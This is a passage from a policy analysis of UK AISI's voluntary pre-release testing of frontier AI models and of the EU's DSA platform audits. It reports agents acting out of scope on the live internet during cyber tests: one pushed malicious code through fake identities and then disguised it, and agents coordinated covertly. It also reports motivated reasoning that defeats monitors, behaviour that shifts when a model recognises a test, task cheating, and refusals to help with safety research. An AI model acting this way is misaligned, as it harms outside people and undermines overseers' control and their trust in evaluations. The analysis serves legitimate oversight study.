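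Washington had probably held that influence since the summer. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises a CNBC report from July that the administration was choosing which organisations received Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, including the members of Project Glasswing. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

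OpenAI had shown some irritation by then. In June it limited the launch of a model at the US government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The companies could perhaps have refused. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" them to stop sharing, but Politico and Bloomberg described a request. Anthropic had good reason to be careful, though. In June the US government had used export restrictions to cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, so an informal request from the same government carried an obvious threat.

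Anthropic has not commented, and nobody has published the date of the White House request, so some doubt remains. Anthropic may have decided to leave AISI out for its own reasons before the request came. It may also have expected the US government to object and so not asked. But the company had let AISI test its models for two years, and AISI had published an evaluation of the first Mythos model in April. Pressure from the US government therefore seems a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of goodwill towards Britain.

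The practical result for AISI was the same. Voluntary access to an American model turned out to need the developer's consent and at least the US government's tolerance. The mandatory test Newton-Rex proposes would remove only the need for the developer's consent.

### Seventeen days later

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary of the report, Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. The minister confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. He gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, where ministers and technology executives had met.

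The White House's reversal meant that American developers could share models with AISI without angering their own government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but it did not require them to. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

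Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, concluded that AISI could no longer count on its privileged access. They want it to do more than test models before release, such as helping British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, would be a good starting point because several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. This wider work would give AISI a purpose if firms stopped sharing their models, but it wouldn't tell the government what a new model can do before its launch.

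The government has published little about what AISI has tested since. On 30 November, an MP asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore replied three days later, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that AISI was on good terms with developers, including Anthropic, and still tested "the world's most capable models" before deployment.

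Elmore did not name any model or say that AISI had tested all of the most capable ones. His answer would be accurate whether AISI had tested two of that autumn's five biggest launches or all five. To find out, readers have to check the developers' system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with their models. If a developer thanks AISI for its tests in a system card, that is good evidence that AISI had some access, but a card that doesn't mention AISI is much weaker evidence that it had none, because the developer decides what to include.

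The government could easily fix this by publishing the names of the models AISI has tested, the dates and the level of access, without revealing any results. Embarrassment is one of the few sanctions available in a voluntary system, and the list could embarrass developers missing from it, though they might object.

### The law that did not arrive

Before it came to power, Labour intended to make the tests compulsory. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary agreement with a statutory code requiring companies to release their test data. As technology secretary that November, he said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

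The government planned a short bill on the most powerful models. According to the *Guardian* in June 2025, it would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing. Ministers delayed it because they wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright. That was bound to take longer because it added a separate, bitter dispute between AI developers and the creative industries.

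The bill would have made it harder for a company to leave AISI out merely because testing was inconvenient, which was the problem in early 2024. It would have helped less in September 2026, when the request came from the White House, because Anthropic would have had to refuse one of the two governments. A statute could at least have let the company tell Washington that it was legally required to share the model.

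Ministers have not formally abandoned legislation, but AISI's recent work assumes that firms will keep cooperating. On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed that access was back, AISI set out plans to develop technical standards with the industry. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes that shared good practice will later become formal standards.

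AISI is not a regulator, so it could hardly have claimed a power to impose rules. The statement also helps reassure developers whose consent AISI still needs. But voluntary standards can later become law, and Parliament could write a sensible duty more easily if AISI and the companies had already agreed on what a good test looks like.

The government has been more willing to spend money than to legislate. The last Spending Review provided £200 million, and the autumn Budget added £500 million to pay for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better security for councils, hospitals and schools. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this was for AISI. More money lets AISI hire people and run more tests on the models it gets, and may make developers more interested in working with it, but does not give AISI a right of access to models.

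### AISI's letter and the four principles

On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were unsure how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

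Burnham read their main conclusion to MPs the next day. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says this as his own comment, just after the quoted passage.

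AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

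Growth this fast makes it more serious for AISI to miss a model. If the length of the tasks AI can manage doubles every five months, and the newest model AISI has seen is five months old, AISI will underestimate that length by about half. The government might then plan its cyber defences around an outdated estimate of the threat.

The letter also exposes a gap in pre-release testing. Tests run shortly before launch come too late for risks that arise during development. A developer can use a new model inside the company for months, including to help build the next one, before it schedules a launch. AISI had already warned in October that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

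Burnham responded on 30 November with four principles for an international agreement:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks effectively.
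4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The third principle is closest to a compulsory audit, but Burnham did not say who would appoint the experts, what they could see or whether a company could refuse. If companies can refuse, the principle describes what AISI already does with the developers that cooperate.

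At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the new principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were themselves worried and thought intervention was needed. He did not say that any company had agreed to let independent experts publish what they find.

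Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies, to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The leaders' summit under the British presidency is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would by then be about five times what it was when he spoke.

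## What UK pre-release testing has found and changed

By May 2024, UK AISI had tested one frontier model before launch, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after. The tests have produced good evidence of how quickly AI's abilities are growing and have led developers to repair some safeguards. There is much less evidence of other effects.

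### How a test runs

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the procedure in detail. AISI called parts of it a pilot, but its 2026 accounts suggest the procedure still works in broadly the same way.

When choosing models to test in its first year, AISI concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. It admitted that this could miss other risky systems.

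AISI then wants the developer to provide both the version of the model that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, and to retrain the model on its own data. If the helpful-only version can plan a serious cyberattack, the safeguards matter much more, and AISI tries to break them.

The tests cover chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, a model's ability to act without human help, effects on users (such as whether a model can manipulate their beliefs), and the strength of the safeguards. The cheapest tests are sets of written questions. Another AI model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and AISI checks its marking against human scores. For cyber skills, AISI often uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system and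 find hidden data. Experts also question models directly. In the most expensive studies, AISI compares people helped by a model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine.

AISI planned three tiers of testing, so that it could save the slow methods for the models that seemed to need them:

| Tier | When AISI uses it | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To spot possible concerns quickly | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
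| 2 | When tier 1 suggests that a dangerous ability has grown | Tests adapted to the model, new attempts to defeat safeguards, some expert questioning | One to two weeks |
| 3 | After a large jump in ability or a worrying tier 2 result | Full expert teams, and sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

A model that went through all three one after another would need a month or more, so the models that most need testing are the most likely to reach their launch date before AISI has finished.

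To save time, AISI writes its tests and drafts its report before it receives the model. This also makes it harder to drop an awkward test afterwards. In 2024 it was considering doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version of each model, but nobody had settled how similar the two versions needed to be.

AISI aims to report its results to the developer before launch. They talk before and during the tests, and AISI asks for the developer's own results to compare with its own. It does not share its full testing method, and it seeks guarantees that the developer will not learn the questions by logging its queries. Inside AISI, only named people can see the material for each exercise, and every major developer and pre-release test has a code name.

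UK pre-release testing does not give models a pass or a fail. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too immature for outsiders to certify a model as safe.

By 2026 AISI had much of the access it had asked for, at least from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its cyber testers routinely switched off the developers' filters. Some of its researchers could read the models' full chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Many cyber tests now use a "cyber range", a simulated network in which an AI agent works through a long attack by itself.

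### From single questions to whole attacks

AISI and its American counterpart published their joint tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* recounts that Claude, when given specialised software, matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and altering DNA and protein sequences. AISI also got past Claude's safeguards in most cases.

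The cyber results for o1 were harder to interpret, because it was ahead of the best comparison model in the American institute's test and behind in AISI's. The American institute used 40 public challenges, and o1 solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Of those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. The two institutes could both be right, since the American gap was only four challenges and a different selection could easily have reversed it.

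AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of results. In late 2023 models completed about 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2025 they completed about half, and a model had for the first time completed an expert-level task, which usually requires ten years' experience. AISI also tested some of the separate skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests were simplified, so the 60% rate does not mean that a model could spread by itself in the real world.

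The same report compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Testers needed about 10 minutes to find a method that got past the first model's protections against biological misuse across a wide range of requests. For the second model they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. They succeeded both times, as they had with every system they had tested. Safeguards also varied considerably between developers and subject areas. In April 2026 testers took six hours to defeat the protections of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against cyber misuse.

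The added hours are useful because most would-be attackers have less skill and patience than AISI's staff. The extra time helps much less once somebody has succeeded and shared the method.

AISI's 2026 tests went beyond single tasks. In April it reported on an attempt by Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in two of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, this difference hardly shows which model was better. The network also had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results apply best to organisations with weak security.

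AISI has also tested whether models do harmful things unasked. It had four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

### What developers changed

The best-documented changes are repairs to safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had been testing the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 since May, about two months before ChatGPT Agent, the first of the two, launched. AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some of these led OpenAI to fix its software, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain the classifiers that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic said the same month that one weakness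 found in its work with the British and American institutes had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that weakness.

OpenAI also changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI defeated them. But the version it then gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. GPT-5.5 is presumably the OpenAI model that Charlie Maynard raised with Narayan in July. The change counts in favour of voluntary testing because an outside test prompted it, but customers had only OpenAI's word that it was good enough.

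Most of these accounts come from the developers, who have an interest in being seen to act on advice. But the accounts are specific enough that AISI could contradict them if they were false.

The official claims are more general. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, say that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. That total alone does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were, whether developers already knew about them, or how many were fixed before launch. It is also an odd measure of success, because it would rise if developers became more careless.

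Nobody has publicly reported that an AISI finding delayed a release. Anthropic paused its next frontier model in November 2026, but the minister who answered an MP's question about the pause did not attribute it to AISI's tests. Developers may have always fixed serious faults in time, or one may have launched even though AISI had found a fault that justified a delay. The public cannot tell which, because AISI does not publish what it tells each developer before a launch.

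### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI had seven models attempt cyber challenges in a total of 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an old one. In 10 of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond its task and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

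In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to complete its challenge by inserting malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. In another run, an agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

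AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters. An OpenAI spokesperson said these conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some of AISI's instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the mistakes do not fully explain their behaviour.

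AISI's monitoring was poor, and nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July only because data was leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as the models became more capable.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its work. By then, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests. Internet access had been standard in cyber tests, but staff now have to justify it for each evaluation.

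Anthropic had made changes too. On 30 July it had disclosed three other incidents, in which its models reached real computer systems because of a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger containment and monitoring, and practices it had developed for outside evaluators. Both organisations planned to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident.

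The incident strengthens the security objection to compulsory access. A law requiring developers to hand over models with their filters off would also need containment rules for the testers, including government ones. But AISI published its account within a week of discovering the problem, named the models and admitted its own errors. A company testing privately would have had good commercial reasons to disclose less.

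### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. They agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved worst and that Anthropic's later models did far better in simulations, but disagreed about how much of the improvement came from Anthropic's training.

AISI's full analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), began by recreating the attack in a simulation. A long-running agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in every observed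 run. When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. An auditor who only interviewed these models would have judged them too favourably.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave a larger number of clearly invalid reasons for this claim than any other model tested. All the invalid reasons that AISI identified favoured continuing the attack. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence for its cause is indirect. Such reasoning makes monitoring harder because a monitor that reads the model's notes will find an excuse for the attack. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a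 similar incident for that reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cyber challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
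| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that holds back because it cannot create an account may go ahead if it can create one.

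Even Opus 5.5's result has limits, because a set of tests with no failures never rules out a small failure rate. If a tester sees no failures in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100 at the 95% confidence level (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 5%). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is a lot of testing when each run is a long attack on a simulated network. The runs may also not be fully independent, since AISI used a single model, Opus 5, to play out all its scenarios.

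More runs would not reveal behaviour that appears only during long use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only in later, monitored use inside the company. Anthropic had found it hard to reproduce long tasks on a live network in a short test. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that there should be more reliance on staged release and continuous monitoring.

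A model can also behave well because it recognises the test. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. When AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models showed much more awareness of being tested, so AISI could not confidently attribute their improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested training may have contributed.

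Both statements could be true, but AISI's is the safer guide for deciding how far to trust the newer models. Evaluators could count only the runs in which a model showed no sign of recognising the test. If a model showed such signs in 180 of 300 runs and never attacked in any of the 300, 120 runs would count. A model with a true attack rate of 1 in 40 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 120 runs without attacking (0.975 to the power of 120). The 120 runs are therefore weaker evidence than the full 300 seemed to be, and the model may have recognised the test in some of them without writing that down.

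A tester can also tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tried this on two Anthropic models, using a programming task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It concerned cheating rather than attacks on people, but it suggests that recognising a test can now change a model's behaviour a great deal.

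Anthropic has looked for signs that its models recognise tests, both inside the models and in what they write. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the test transcripts it examined for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Another pseudonymous writer, cheema (2026), complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers need the size of the effect to know how far to discount a good result.

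A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its notes that its tool results were fabricated. If it treated the exercise as a game, its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously. In July, Mythos 5 had described a real person it was targeting as simulated.

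### What the public is told

AISI has become more open since 2024. The Chancellor revealed its first pre-release test in that year's Budget, and AISI's progress report in May did not name the model. By the time Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had published performance tests of two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2026 it published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a separate report on GPT-6 Astra, and its accounts of the July incident.

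It is unclear how AISI decides which results to publish. If it tests a model and publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether the results were uninteresting, alarming or commercially sensitive. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers many models but does not name most of those behind its figures. It is useful to a minister who wants to know where AI is heading, but much less useful to a hospital choosing between two products. Results can also arrive late. The joint report on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about four weeks after the model's release.

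AISI shares its tools more freely than its results. AISI says that, besides Inspect, it has released Transect, a free program that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. Other testers can use some of AISI's methods, but they cannot repeat a pre-release test unless the developer gives them the same access that AISI had.

Some secrecy is justified, because details of a test could help an attacker and test questions soon become useless once published. But neither is a reason to withhold the name of a model already on sale.

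In January, Narayan declined to list the developers that had shared models. He could reasonably have worried that a list would reveal an unannounced product, but that concern no longer applies once the product has launched.

Even a published list of tested models could mislead, because it would include GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards AISI could not check. To be useful, the list would also need to show whether AISI saw the version that customers received and whether it had time to retest the developer's fixes.

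## What compulsory published audits have found

Two full rounds of the EU's compulsory audit reports came out in late 2024 and late 2025, and a third was appearing in late 2026. Auditors found many breaches in how platforms handle reports and complaints from users. They found far fewer in the platforms' feeds, but this is weak evidence that the feeds comply, because the platforms largely supplied the definitions the auditors used to test them.

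### The rules in Article 37

Article 37 of the DSA covers services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include American social networks, Chinese shops such as Temu and Shein, and several pornography sites (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the number of companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

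The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). A service's first audit covers a period starting four months after the company learns of its designation, and the auditor has to finish within a year of that start. The company then has three months to publish the audit, so the first public audit of ChatGPT may not appear until about March 2028.

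The auditor checks the company's compliance with nearly all of its duties under the DSA, from handling complaints to assessing risks, and with any codes of conduct it has signed. Before the work starts, the company must describe its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then give the auditor prompt access to all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. It may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

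The company chooses and pays the auditor, within limits. Under Article 37 (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), the auditor must be independent of the company and free of conflicts of interest. It can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. According to Wagner (2022), in *The next step towards auditing intermediaries*, the European Parliament had wanted a stricter rule that would have banned auditors from providing any services to the platform for 12 months before and after the audit.

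For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the company's benchmarks.
- **Negative:** the company did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach any of these conclusions with enough confidence has to explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative. The overall opinion is therefore nearly useless for comparing companies, since a platform that sends some notices late gets the same one as a platform that breaks half its duties. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one has about a 95% chance of a negative opinion (1 − 0.94^50).

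If the audit result is not fully positive, the company has a month to write an "implementation report" on what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. The public versions can leave out confidential information and details that would endanger security or harm users, but regulators get the full text.

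A negative opinion carries no penalty. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but only after investigating and proving the breach itself.

The Commission refused a request for a platform's risk assessment because it presumed that such reports should stay secret, partly to protect the purpose of the audit. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found this to be maladministration.

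### The rules on testing algorithms

The 2024 regulation distinguishes a "test", which is a measurement, experiment or other check, from a "substantive analytical procedure", which is an assessment of information such as design documents or system logs. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls and analyse information about each duty. They need to test the algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or decide that a test is necessary.

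Suppose a video app has a "not interested" button. An auditor could test a control by checking that a manager approved every change to the button's code, or could read the design documents. The auditor could also press the button on 50 dieting videos, count how many of the next 500 recommendations are about dieting, and compare that with the count for an account that never pressed it. Only this last test shows whether the button works. An auditor with no doubts can skip it, even though running it is one of the best ways to find a reason for doubt.

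The regulation's preamble goes further. It states that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, and suggests independently reproducing a company's accuracy figures, using simulated environments, and scraping or attacking the live service. But a preamble guides how a law is interpreted and does not itself create duties.

The rules on samples are stronger. Auditors have to justify their sample size and consider personalisation and groups such as children. A simple random sample can easily miss harms to a small group. If 3% of a service's users are children, a random sample of 1,000 accounts will include about 30 of them. If a harm affects one child in 20, there is about a one in five chance (0.95^30) that none of those 30 will have experienced it.

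The biggest weakness is that the auditor has to base the audit criteria on the company's own benchmarks. Under the preamble, the auditor should give a positive conclusion with comments if the company meets a benchmark that the auditor finds too low. This lets a company help set the standards it is audited against, though the approach is understandable because the DSA is new and somebody had to turn its vague phrases into something an auditor could check.

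### The results so far

The first round covered 19 services, whose reports were due in late November 2024 (Agence Europe, *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports*, 2024). Three of the "Big Four" accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of those audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consultancy FTI audited X.

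KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of both rounds. KPMG has an interest in showing that the audits work, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services counted | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
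| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but platforms may not have improved that much. The percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and four of the services in the 2025 count were new. One of them, the pornography site Stripchat, got the only fully positive opinion, although the Commission had been investigating it since May 2025 over its protection of children. That is a reason for caution about what a clean audit means, though an investigation does not prove a breach.

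The figures for single companies can also mislead. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second, at 23%. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025 (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). Neither was necessarily late, because the Commission designated both in mid-2024 and the regulation's timetable gave Temu until about the end of December and XNXX until February 2026.

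The table lists duties with some of the highest failure rates in 2025, among those for which KPMG gives figures in both years. The last two rows show the duties on recommendation algorithms for comparison.

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it (Article 16.5) | 15% | 43% |
| Stop processing reports and complaints from people who repeatedly make unfounded ones (23.2) | 15% | 25% |
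| Tell users the outcome of their complaints promptly (20.5) | 15% | 24% |
| Publish figures on disputes and suspensions (24.1) | 36% | 24% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" (22.1) | 0% | 23% |
| Publish proper reports on content moderation (15.1) | 31% | 22% |
| Explain how recommendation algorithms work and let users adjust them (27) | 13–25% | 0% |
| Offer a feed that does not profile the user (38) | 22% | 0% |

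The duties with the highest failure rates are mostly ones an auditor can check by counting. For example, an auditor can sample 200 reports of illegal content and check whether each person got a reply and how long it took. An auditor has far less to count when the duty is to assess a feed's effect on public debate. The failure rates may therefore reflect which duties are easy to audit as much as where platforms behave worst.

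These findings are still useful. Someone who reports a threat and never hears back has been denied a legal right, and outsiders would struggle to learn how often this happens without an audit.

Some of the third round's reports had not appeared by 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), so it is too early for a comparable count. Most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which give auditors an outside standard, though not a binding one. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

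### How auditors examined the feeds

Article 27 requires a platform to explain the "main parameters" of its recommendation algorithms in plain language, including why some matter more than others. If it offers several options for ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Neither article covers harm caused by a feed, so a platform could comply with both while promoting quarrels.

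No auditor found a breach of either article in 2025, but many complained that platforms gave too little detail about how they weighted the parameters. In the simple ranking formula at the start, a reply counted ten times as much as a like. A help page stating that the feed considers likes and replies would be accurate, but users would not learn from it that replies count for more.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how auditors handled these duties at six services in the first round. The institute found that the companies had defined the key terms very differently. TikTok defined "main parameters" as broad categories of signals, while Snap defined them as the primary factors determining the output. YouTube's and X's audits gave no definition.

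The control has to be "directly and easily accessible" to users. Snap took "easily accessible" to mean available to all users, so a control six menus deep could pass. Pinterest promised a pop-up and then a setting that users could reach in two clicks. TikTok redacted its definition, so readers cannot tell what its auditor was checking. Before the audits began, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had asked the Commission for stronger oversight of redactions.

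The auditors' methods differed just as much. This is how they checked whether users could really change their feeds:

| Service | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Questioned managers, asked about non-compliance and judged whether the control was easy to reach |
| YouTube | Read code and documents, looked at screenshots, and compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
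| Pinterest | Checked that opting out of profiling affected the system's main parameters |
| Snap | Read the code behind the setting in the live service, along with documents and dashboards |
| TikTok | Walked through the controls and examined whether they altered the recommendations |
| X | Read public information and internal documents |

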